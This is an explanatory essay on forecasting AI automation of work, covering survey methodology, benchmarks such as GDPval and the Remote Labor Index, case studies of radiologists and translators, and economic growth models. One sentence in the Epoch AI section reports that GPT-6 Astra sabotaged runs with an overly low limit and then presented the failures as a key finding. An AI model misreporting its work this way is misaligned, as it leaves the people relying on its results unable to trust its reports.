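In its first round of questions, in 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Panellists then estimated what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

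A November 2025 post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the share of experts who will agree an event has happened is a different quantity from the probability that it happens. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists will agree in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. A respondent who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, since nearly all of them will agree if it happens.

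Progress in AI is harder to judge than an eruption, so the panel would probably be divided, but the answers still wouldn't be probabilities. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert would then expect 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%, or 26%, of the panel to choose it. Read as a probability, that answer would be more than twice the 10% chance the expert gives rapid progress.

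The post also criticised the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had no slower scenario to choose, and including so much progress in the slow scenario may have raised people's expectations.

One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, agreed that the report should describe each scenario as only the best match of the three, but defended the use of probabilities. The author argued that when people predict the panel's verdict, the institute can later score their predictions and reward accuracy. The author added that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

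The institute changed the report in early December 2025, after the blogger titotal had also discussed the problem. The report now describes 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose rapid progress. The institute also corrected its announcement of the panel. Nobody can work out from the answers what probability the experts would have given to rapid progress.

The AGI question from 2026 avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The answer is still a forecast about agreement, so if panellists are slow to recognise AGI, or keep raising their standards, the date on which most of them agree will be later than the date AGI arrives.

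### Whether accurate short-term forecasts make distant dates more credible

The AI Digest survey also included forecasts for the end of 2025, which, unlike those for 2040, can already be scored. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
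| Fixing software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate, though some were easier to make than they look. About two-thirds of the forecasters answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which had already raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The forecasts about AI's effects outside the laboratory were much less accurate.

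The AI Futures Project noted that the respondents had been about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI later than 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it by then, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

These results therefore give little reason to trust either group more than the other. Evidence favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. Two people might both predict a score of 40% on a mathematics test, even if one thinks a system with a near-perfect score could soon do most jobs and the other thinks it would still lack the necessary judgement and reliability. A result of 40.7% fits both views equally well. Epoch AI sees this kind of disagreement between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Erdil.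 They disagree more about what high benchmark scores mean for the rest of the economy than about how fast scores will rise.

The comparison also covers a narrow range of opinion. Ninety per cent of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so most people in the "later" group had dates in the 2030s. Their success doesn't support a date of 2060, let alone 2098. And one year's results can't show whether someone understands obstacles that might appear only after ten years.

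Large short-term errors are more informative if the distant date depends on the same assumption about the pace of progress. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. Even so, the median expert had expected that result to take five years. LEAP asked for its AGI dates in spring 2026, so panellists could allow for this error but not for the mathematical results of that autumn.

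Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same tendency over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. The progress those company heads predicted for the next six months usually took between six and 18 months. This is a reason to move slow forecasts earlier, but an executive who is roughly right about next year's models may still be wrong about when the work of surgeons and electricians will be automated.

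The forecasts by Erdil and Kokotajlo will be easier to tell apart, because they give different probabilities that the rapid improvement will happen before 2029. If someone trusts both equally and takes Erdil's probability as 20% and Kokotajlo's as 50%, they should trust Kokotajlo's view 2.5 times as much as Erdil's if the improvement happens by then. If it doesn't, Erdil's view becomes 1.6 times as credible as Kokotajlo's (80% against 50%), which is still far from enough to settle which of them is right.

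## Whether doing every task of a job amounts to doing the job

Thresholds such as "90% of paid tasks" count tasks, but most people who quote these forecasts want to know about jobs. Moving from one to the other looks easy. If machines can do everything a bookkeeper does, surely they can do the bookkeeper's job. The argument relies on four assumptions:

- A job is a bundle of tasks.
- It is possible to list every task in the bundle.
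- An employer can hand each task to a machine separately.
- The machine's results fit together without a person.

These assumptions matter because nearly all the evidence about AI concerns separate tasks, so anyone who draws a conclusion about jobs has to add the tasks up.

### How economists came to divide jobs into tasks

The idea that a job is a bundle of tasks is now standard in labour economics, largely because of a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. Economists had noticed that demand for educated workers rose as computers spread, but this didn't explain what the computers were doing. Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, meaning those that follow rules a programmer can write down, such as adding up a column of figures. They argued that computers also make workers more productive at tasks that involve solving new problems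 or dealing with people. In US data from 1960 to 1998, routine work declined fastest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. It also declined within individual occupations, so a job's tasks can change while its title stays the same.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built a model of the economy on this idea. Production requires a range of tasks, and each goes to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. If a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks 15 invoices an hour, each check costs $2, so a machine that can do it for $1.50 takes over the task. As Restrepo explains in *Automation* (2023), machines replace labour in a widening range of tasks, which lowers costs but leaves less work for the people who used to do them. In the simplest version of the model, the cost comparison for checking invoices doesn't depend on whether people or machines do the tasks before and after.

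Studies of "exposure" apply the same approach to real occupations. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They and other AI researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, and a program extended the labels to 702. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used data on what individual workers did and estimated 9%. People with the same job title often do different work, and many workers in the "high-risk" occupations spent part of their time on tasks that were hard to automate.

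In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated how exposed the tasks in the O*NET database were to language models. A task counted as exposed if a model, sometimes with extra software, could at least halve the time needed to do it without lowering the quality. They estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. A task that takes half as long still takes someone's time, so these figures are not the shares of jobs that will disappear.

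An average score also doesn't show how exposure is distributed across tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured exposure task by task from 2010 to 2023. Demand for workers fell as their average exposure rose, but for a given average it fell less when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could move their effort to the others.

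### Work that no list includes

To automate a job task by task, an employer needs a complete list of its tasks, and the usual lists are short. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on office work from 44 occupations. O*NET lists 1,470 tasks for these occupations, or about 33 each.

Lists of a job's tasks leave out much of what employees do. Trade unions exploit this in a work-to-rule, a protest in which employees do exactly what their contracts and manuals require. The organisation usually slows down badly, because manuals typically don't tell employees to notice that an order looks wrong or to warn a colleague about a difficult customer.

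A large part of this unlisted work is finding out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting their instructions to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it failed to work out the missing context. Experts did, however, rate 89% of the tasks with full instructions as specified about as clearly as real assignments. Some professionals do receive clear instructions, usually because a manager has already worked out what is needed.

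This work can be counted as tasks too, by adding "notice when an order looks wrong" and "coordinate with the warehouse" to the list. HLMI then requires both, and doing every task does amount to doing the job. But it becomes much harder to establish that machines can do every task, and a high score on 1,000 well-specified tasks is weak evidence that they can.

### Handing over one task at a time

Even when every task in a job has been listed, an employer may gain nothing by giving just one of them to a machine. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps and uses the word "chain" for an unbroken run of steps that AI can do. Long chains are valuable because they reduce the number of handovers between people and machines, each of which takes time.

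Suppose a job has ten steps of ten minutes each, and AI can do five of them almost instantly. For each unbroken run of AI steps, a person spends 12 minutes explaining what is needed and checking the result. If the five steps are next to each other, the person spends 12 minutes to save 50. If they alternate with human steps, the person spends 60 minutes to save 50, so the employer is better off without AI. Both jobs would have an exposure score of 50%.

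Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in real work. The steps that AI carries out tend to cluster, and AI does less in jobs whose exposed steps are scattered. But the same logic can speed up automation. Once AI does the steps on either side, it may be worth giving it the step in between, even if a person would do it better.

Responsibility is harder to hand over to a machine than most tasks. When a bridge design is wrong, courts and insurers expect a person to answer for it. This is mostly a matter of law and custom, which the survey's tests of capability leave out. But capability does include the behaviour expected of a responsible person, such as checking their own work and stopping to ask when something seems dangerous.

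Interviews by Anthropic's economists suggest that work given to contractors is the easiest to separate from a job. The economists spoke to people at 58 US firms, according to Qubit's Hungarian news report *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). Only two firms had eliminated a role completely and dismissed someone as a result, but nine had cut back on contractors, including developers, lawyers and customer-service staff. A firm that has described a task clearly enough to send it to a contractor abroad can often send it to a machine instead. All 58 firms were Anthropic's customers and the sample wasn't random, so the counts are only illustrative.

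### Small errors over many steps

A machine that is good at every step may still be bad at the whole job, because errors accumulate. If a job has twenty steps and the machine gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 99% per step, it is 82%.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
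| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To complete twenty steps without an error 95% of the time, a machine would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. Even a score of 95% on a test of single tasks falls well short of that.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, but neither is always true. Suppose the machine misinterprets one job in twenty and gets every step of it wrong, but does all the other jobs perfectly. It would be 95% reliable at each step and would also complete 95% of whole jobs correctly.

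Checking the work also improves reliability. If a second program catches 80% of the errors, never rejects good work and gives the machine one more attempt at each step where it catches an error, the reliability of each step rises from 95% to 98.8%. The chance of getting all twenty steps right rises from 36% to 79%. People also make mistakes over long jobs and rely on checking to correct them.

Small improvements compound over many steps, just as small errors do. Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% raises the reliability of a twenty-step sequence from about 36% to 82%. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once and rarely jumps ahead on a few. Whole jobs could still become automatable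 quite suddenly, because a gradual rise in the reliability of each step produces a steep rise over a long sequence.

### When one weak step spoils the product

In some work, one bad step ruins everything else. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 and named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In the model, a product's value depends on the qualities of all its steps multiplied together, so if one step has a quality of zero, the product is worthless however good the others are. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

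In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. For example, a consultant might have six hours for research, analysis and a presentation. The quality of a task is 80% if the consultant spends two hours on it, 90% with three and 95% with six.

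| Who does the work | Quality of the product |
|---|---|
| Consultant does all three tasks | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% |
| Machine does one task at 80% | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65% |
| Machine does two tasks at 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 61% |

Giving the machine one task improves the product, even though the machine does that task no better than the consultant did. Leaving costs aside, this would be worthwhile even if the machine's quality were only 65%. Giving the machine another task makes the product worse, because the consultant now has three hours for that task and does it at 90%. The machine would need a quality of about 85% to be worth using for it. Exposure scores don't capture this because they compare the machine with the worker one task at a time.

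The consultant's remaining work also becomes more valuable as the machines improve. If machines do the other two tasks at 80% quality, raising the quality of the consultant's task by ten percentage points improves the product by 6.4 points. At 95%, the same improvement adds 9 points. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while machines take over part of their job, and that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

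This protection lasts only while people do some task better than machines. Once a machine does the last such task as well as the consultant, no bottleneck remains that the consultant can be paid to handle. The O-ring model therefore doesn't refute the inference that machines able to do every task could do every job. It does show that machines must do all the tasks to a high standard at once, and that automating nine tasks out of ten can affect workers very differently from automating all ten.

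### Machines that don't copy the job

Firms can avoid some of these problems by reorganising the work. A dishwasher, for example, cleans dishes without copying how a person washes them at a sink. Autor, Levy and Murnane described a less obvious case in a 2002 study of a large US bank. Different clerks had handled different problems with cheques, such as overdrafts and requests to stop a payment. Digital images of the cheques led the bank to divide this work differently among its clerks, giving each one all the problems for a particular set of accounts.

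Reorganisation could favour machines in the same way. Much coordination exists only because no one person has all the necessary skills. A single model that can write, program and draw would not need the meetings that a writer, a programmer and a designer hold to coordinate their work. A list of today's tasks can therefore overstate what a machine has to do, as well as omit some of it.

So far, reorganising work around AI has often broadened people's jobs. Qubit reports that the firms that seemed to do best made employees responsible for whole processes, so developers also helped plan the product and talked to customers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, similarly found clients combining tasks in new ways and setting larger budgets for AI-related projects. People in these broader jobs are doing what AI can't yet do reliably, so the jobs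 may not last.

### GDPval: separate pieces of work

Two tests on real paid work show how much the size of the assignment matters. GDPval uses single assignments, each with a product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI models' results with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

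Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the first results, from autumn 2025. Its work was at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 reached about 85% in April 2026, by OpenAI's count.

These scores don't translate directly into savings, because someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

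*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the time for the review, *w* is the share of tasks the model does well enough and *H* is the time the expert would need alone. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and its *w* was 39%, so *T* comes to about 360 minutes. The model worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but the task got done only 1.12 times as fast.

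With a success rate of 85%, the same formula gives about 174 minutes. Even at 100%, it gives 113.5 minutes, nearly all of it for the review. As long as an expert checks everything this thoroughly, work can't get more than about 3.6 times faster, however good the model is. The formula slightly understates the time the model saves, because human work often needs a review too. But it also ignores the harm from rare disasters. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer.

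### The Remote Labor Index: whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers larger pieces of work. It collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, each with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The projects range from architecture and product design to video, games and data analysis, and took people 29 hours on average. Three reviewers decide by majority whether an AI's version is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

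In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*.

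Larger budgets and an added review step explain part of the rise. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a limit of $30 per project for the early tests. By July the Center for AI Safety was allowing $150 per project for Fable 5, and a second AI agent criticised each result so that the first could revise it. Customers could use the same setup, though, and $150 is still less than the median project price of $200.

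A modest improvement in the reliability of each step could produce the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. If every project had twenty equally difficult steps, the reliability of each would need to rise only from about 83% to 96%. The Center for AI Safety says the score is doubling every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen objects that this is a forecast and that a percentage can't keep doubling. Two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

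### Why the scores differ

The same models do far better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One assignment | A whole freelance project |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Comparison with a professional's work | Without labels | Reviewers know which is the professional's |
| Left out | Physical work, communication with other people | Physical work, client contact, teamwork |
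| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 85% | 6.3% |

The difficulty of combining tasks explains only part of the gap. When Mazeika and colleagues analysed the AI systems' work in 2025, they found that 36% of the results were incomplete and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. But 46% were of poor quality, including childish drawings and robotic voices, which are failures at the tasks themselves.

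The two tests also cover different kinds of work. GDPval consists largely of office documents, while the Remote Labor Index includes much more design, video, sound and 3D modelling. So some of the gap would probably remain even if both used single assignments.

If accumulating errors were the main problem, models should succeed less often on longer tasks. They do on GDPval, where they get their best results on tasks of under two hours. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success stays level or rises slightly with the time a person needs. Models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. For these projects, the kind of skill required seems to matter more than the number of steps.

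Neither test covers a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the assignments are too self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of entire professions. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree with them on what they want and respond when they dislike the first draft.

Staff at Epoch AI came closer to testing a job by giving models their own regular work, including gathering context. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye found that the best models met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. They would still have rejected or revised every one of those results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding. In Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026),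 none of six models met the standard for employees. Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because a model could usually do it acceptably in one attempt, and the staff now partly automate it.

Work that is two-thirds right can still take a lot of human time to correct. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* counts 10,760 listings on Freelancer.com for correcting AI's work, after an 87% increase between August 2025 and June 2026. One editor spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet.

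### Radiologists

Radiology is the best-known example of a job predicted to disappear because of AI's progress on its central task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read images better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. The next year, a Stanford team reported that its model CheXNet was better than radiologists at detecting pneumonia in a set of chest X-rays.

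Radiologists have nevertheless done well. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, or roughly 9% more after inflation.

Radiologists spend less of their time reading images than outsiders assume. A 2013 study in Vancouver found that it took up 36% of their time. They also advise other doctors, supervise scans, carry out procedures and teach. If AI halved the time spent reading images, it would free 18% of their working time, and growing demand for scans could easily fill that.

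Reading an image is also more than one task. A radiologist looking for pneumonia will notice a broken rib too, while many AI products check for only a few conditions in one type of scan. The accuracy of these products often drops at hospitals whose images weren't in the training data.

Combining a machine's work with a person's is also difficult. In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists who saw an AI's predictions were no more accurate on average than those who didn't, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. The researchers concluded that it would often be better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone.

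But the number of radiologists is weak evidence of what machines can do, since laws and liability also keep people in the job. Breast screening in Sweden shows that AI can take on more of the work. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but in a trial with over 100,000 women, an AI system picked out the lower-risk scans, which then needed only one reader. This cut readings by 44%. The final results, published in January 2026, showed no increase in cancers discovered between screenings. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial didn't test whether the machine could work alone.

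### Translators

Translators have fared worse, because translating a text is often all the client wants. A company that needs to understand a foreign letter can paste it into a free program instead of hiring a translator. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found in 2025 that translator employment had grown more slowly in the parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that there would otherwise have been about 28,000 more new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

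Official US figures show little sign of decline for translators and interpreters. There were about 75,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $59,440, and the government expects slight growth over the following decade. But interpreters work with speech, often in courts and hospitals, so written translation could be declining even if the combined figures are not.

Evidence about translators alone is less reassuring. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors in Britain, 36% of the translators who responded had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese business report, cites a count of over 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025, in which translation listings fell by 20%, less than writing (32%) or IT (27%). Such counts can't show how much of the fall is due to AI.

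Many translators now correct machine translations, usually at a lower rate per word. In Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses research by David Autor and Neil Thompson that helps to explain the drop in pay. When machines take over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and wages tend to rise. If they take over the expert part instead, more people can do the rest, and wages tend to fall even if employment grows. Fluent machine translation removes much of the expert work from an ordinary text, whereas a radiologist using software that flags possible tumours still needs most of their expertise.

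Specialist translators have more protection because their clients can't tolerate even rare mistakes. Suppose a machine makes one serious error in every 1,000 sentences. A 500-sentence contract would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one, so the client would need someone who could find such errors.

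## Whether automatable jobs mean an automated economy

If machines stopped making serious mistakes, even specialist translation would be automatable, but it would not be automated until clients used the machines instead of people. The survey's dates for full automation of labour (FAOL) concern only whether jobs are automatable, so most people could still be in work when FAOL is reached.

The economist Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI capable of "amazing things" has no economic effect if nobody uses it. How long employers would take to adopt it depends on costs, equipment, laws, how firms organise work and what customers want.

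### What a machine costs in use

The survey's test for single tasks leaves out running costs, so a task can pass it years before any business wants to automate it. In 2024 Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied the tasks in US jobs that computer vision (software that interprets images) could do. They estimated the cost of a sufficiently accurate system for each task and compared it with the wages employers paid for the task. Automation was worthwhile for tasks that accounted for only 23% of those wages.

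One of their examples is a small bakery, where checking ingredients by eye is about 6% of the bakers' work. If the bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year, a camera system could save about $14,000 a year, much less than the system would cost. A system costing $100,000 a year would pay for itself only in a company with at least 35 bakers.

Svanberg and colleagues also estimated that if the systems became 50% cheaper every year, it would take until 2026 for half of the vision tasks to be worth automating. People would still be cheaper for some of the tasks in 2042.

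AI has become cheaper much faster than that, at least by one measure. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a machine that cost 100 times as much as a person would become cheaper than the person in under two years, compared with almost seven if its cost only halved each year. A bakery can also now show a photograph to a general-purpose model, which avoids much of the development work that the 2024 study counted. The 23% is therefore probably too low today.

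But computing is only part of the cost. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on an automated process, with $20,000 for computing and $80,000 for preparing data, connecting software and checking results. If computing becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls by 18%, to about $81,500. AI might eventually do the other work, but the benchmark figure doesn't measure that.

Human attention can be scarce even at a company that builds AI models. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Cheaper computing wouldn't shorten that wait. The article also reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

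Adoption may also be slow because the old method is still cheaper. American farmers took from about 1910 to 1960 to replace horses with tractors. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri found that they could explain this without assuming farmers were stubborn or badly informed. Tractors kept improving throughout the period, and horses, which needed more labour, stayed profitable until wages rose. If AI pushes wages down, it could slow its own adoption by keeping human labour cheap.

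### Robots, rules and reorganisation

A company can copy software to a million computers in a day, but physical work requires a machine in each place where the work happens. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, most of them far less versatile than a person. Suppose manufacturers could make that many general-purpose robots in the first year, and that automating the world's physical work would take a billion. They would need about 11 years if production doubled every year, or about 24 if it grew by 30% a year. These rough figures leave out repairs and replacements, but they suggest that the time needed to make enough robots could delay automation by a decade or more after somebody builds a good one.

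The delay from law and liability is the hardest to predict, because it depends on decisions rather than technology. US regulators took less than a year to change their minds about warning lights on driverless trucks. Trains on London's Victoria line have run automatically between stations since the line opened in 1968, but each still has a member of staff in the cab, partly because of safety procedures and industrial relations. Rules also differ between countries, so a job might disappear in one decades before it does in another.

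Some of the longest delays come from reorganising firms. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied how the American telephone company AT&T replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the 1880s, but AT&T began using it only in the late 1910s and didn't finish until the late 1970s. The operators' work was connected to almost every other part of the business, from billing to the telephones in people's homes, so the company had to change those too. At first, the machines were also profitable only in large cities.

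Firms face similar problems with AI. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, explained them at a September 2026 discussion at Harvard, according to a Chinese report, 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. He said that a model needs information about the business as well as ability, and that large companies keep that information in separate systems with restricted access. They have to pay to reorganise it before they see any benefit, so productivity may stay flat or even fall before it rises.

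Customers can also delay automation if they prefer to be served by people. Lifts that passengers could operate themselves were available by the 1890s, but many buildings still employed operators in 1950, partly because passengers felt safer with one. The economist James Bessen found that lift operator was the only one of about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census that had since disappeared mainly because of automation. Customers' preference for human workers, which the survey sets aside, could keep people in work long after FAOL.

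Workers who don't want AI in their jobs can also slow an automation project, though an employer can overrule them. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports on a poll of almost 52,000 Americans for Anthropic in late 2025. About 75% rated AI at least as good as people at research, but nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even for the tasks at which they thought it most capable.

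These delays can overlap, so it would be a mistake to add them all together. Factories can build robots while lawmakers write the rules for using them. For any one job, the slowest of these changes matters most. But jobs also depend on each other, so a delay in one part of the economy can limit what automation achieves in the rest.

### How the last tasks limit growth

In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model of economic growth in which tasks are complements, meaning that more of one can't easily make up for too little of another. For example, a builder with unlimited free bricks still needs someone to put on the roof. As machines make some tasks cheap, the economy spends a growing share of its money on the tasks that remain expensive. Farming, the standard example, employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now, although farms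 produce far more food. Further improvements in farming therefore add little to total output.

A simple version of the model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that output is the harmonic mean of productivity in all tasks:

*Y* = 1 / (*s*₁/*a*₁ + *s*₂/*a*₂ + …),

where each *s* is the share of today's working time that a task takes up, and each *a* is how many times more productive the task has become. Today every *a* is 1 and so is *Y*. If machines make a task free, its *a* is infinite and it drops out of the sum.

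If half of all tasks no longer need human labour, a product that took 100 hours of work takes 50, so the same workforce can make twice as much. The table shows the increase in output for other shares of tasks, and for the case where the automated tasks still need a tenth of the labour they did before.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if those tasks are free | Output if they are ten times as productive |
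|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | No limit | 10 times |

Automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, and so does going from 98% to 99%. As long as people have to do 1% of the work, output can't exceed 100 times today's level, however good the machines are at everything else. This limit disappears only at 100%, and even then land, energy and raw materials would impose limits that this formula leaves out.

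A date for "most tasks" is therefore a poor guide to what happens to the economy. Suppose two forecasters both expect machines to do 90% of tasks by 2040, but one expects the rest to follow by 2045 and the other by 2100. In the first forecast, human labour stops limiting growth within five years of 2040. In the second, it limits growth for another 60 years.

Partial automation is still important. Doubling output takes about 35 years at 2% growth, and a tenfold increase over ten years would require growth of 26% a year. Growth also depends on the speed of automation. Under the formula, output would grow steadily by 2% a year if half of the remaining tasks became free every 35 years, and by 7% if this happened every ten years. Aghion and colleagues similarly found that growth can stay constant while machines take over a fixed share of the remaining tasks each year.

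The calculation assumes that workers whose tasks are automated move to the tasks that remain. If half the tasks were automated and those workers couldn't learn the other half, the remaining tasks would take as long as before, so output wouldn't rise and half the workforce would have nothing to do. A rapid change could therefore produce much less growth than the table shows, and much more unemployment.

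The main dispute is over how easily one task can replace another. If live concerts stay expensive while films become free, people may watch more films. If substitution is easy enough, output can grow without limit even though people still do some tasks. In the harmonic-mean model, substitution is never that easy. Economists usually find that broad categories such as food, housing and health care are hard to substitute for each other, which supports the model, but that evidence comes from an economy in which nothing is close to free.

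The economy also creates new kinds of work. Carnegie Endowment researchers note in a paper on AI and labour that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940. If new tasks keep appearing and people do them first, machines may never do 100% of tasks. That is less likely after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), since machines that were better at every existing task would probably learn new ones quickly too.

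### Work for people when machines are better at everything

People might keep working even after machines outperform them at every task, because of what economists call comparative advantage. David Ricardo explained in 1817 why England and Portugal could both gain from trade even if Portugal made both wine and cloth with less labour. Portugal's advantage was greatest in wine, so it did better to have its workers make wine and to buy cloth from England. The economics writer Noah Smith applied this argument to AI in a 2024 essay.

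Suppose an hour on a large computer can produce either research worth $1,000 or as much bookkeeping as a person does in 20 hours. The computer is better than people at both. But using it for bookkeeping means giving up $1,000 of research, or $50 for each hour of human work it replaces. An employer would do better to hire a bookkeeper at any wage below $50 an hour and use the computer for research.

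This works only if computing power is scarce. Suppose there were so many computers that all the valuable research was already being done, and the best remaining use of an extra hour of computing was worth $40. Replacing an hour of human bookkeeping would then cost $2, and no employer would pay a bookkeeper more than that. People could still have work because of comparative advantage, but the wage might be too low to live on.

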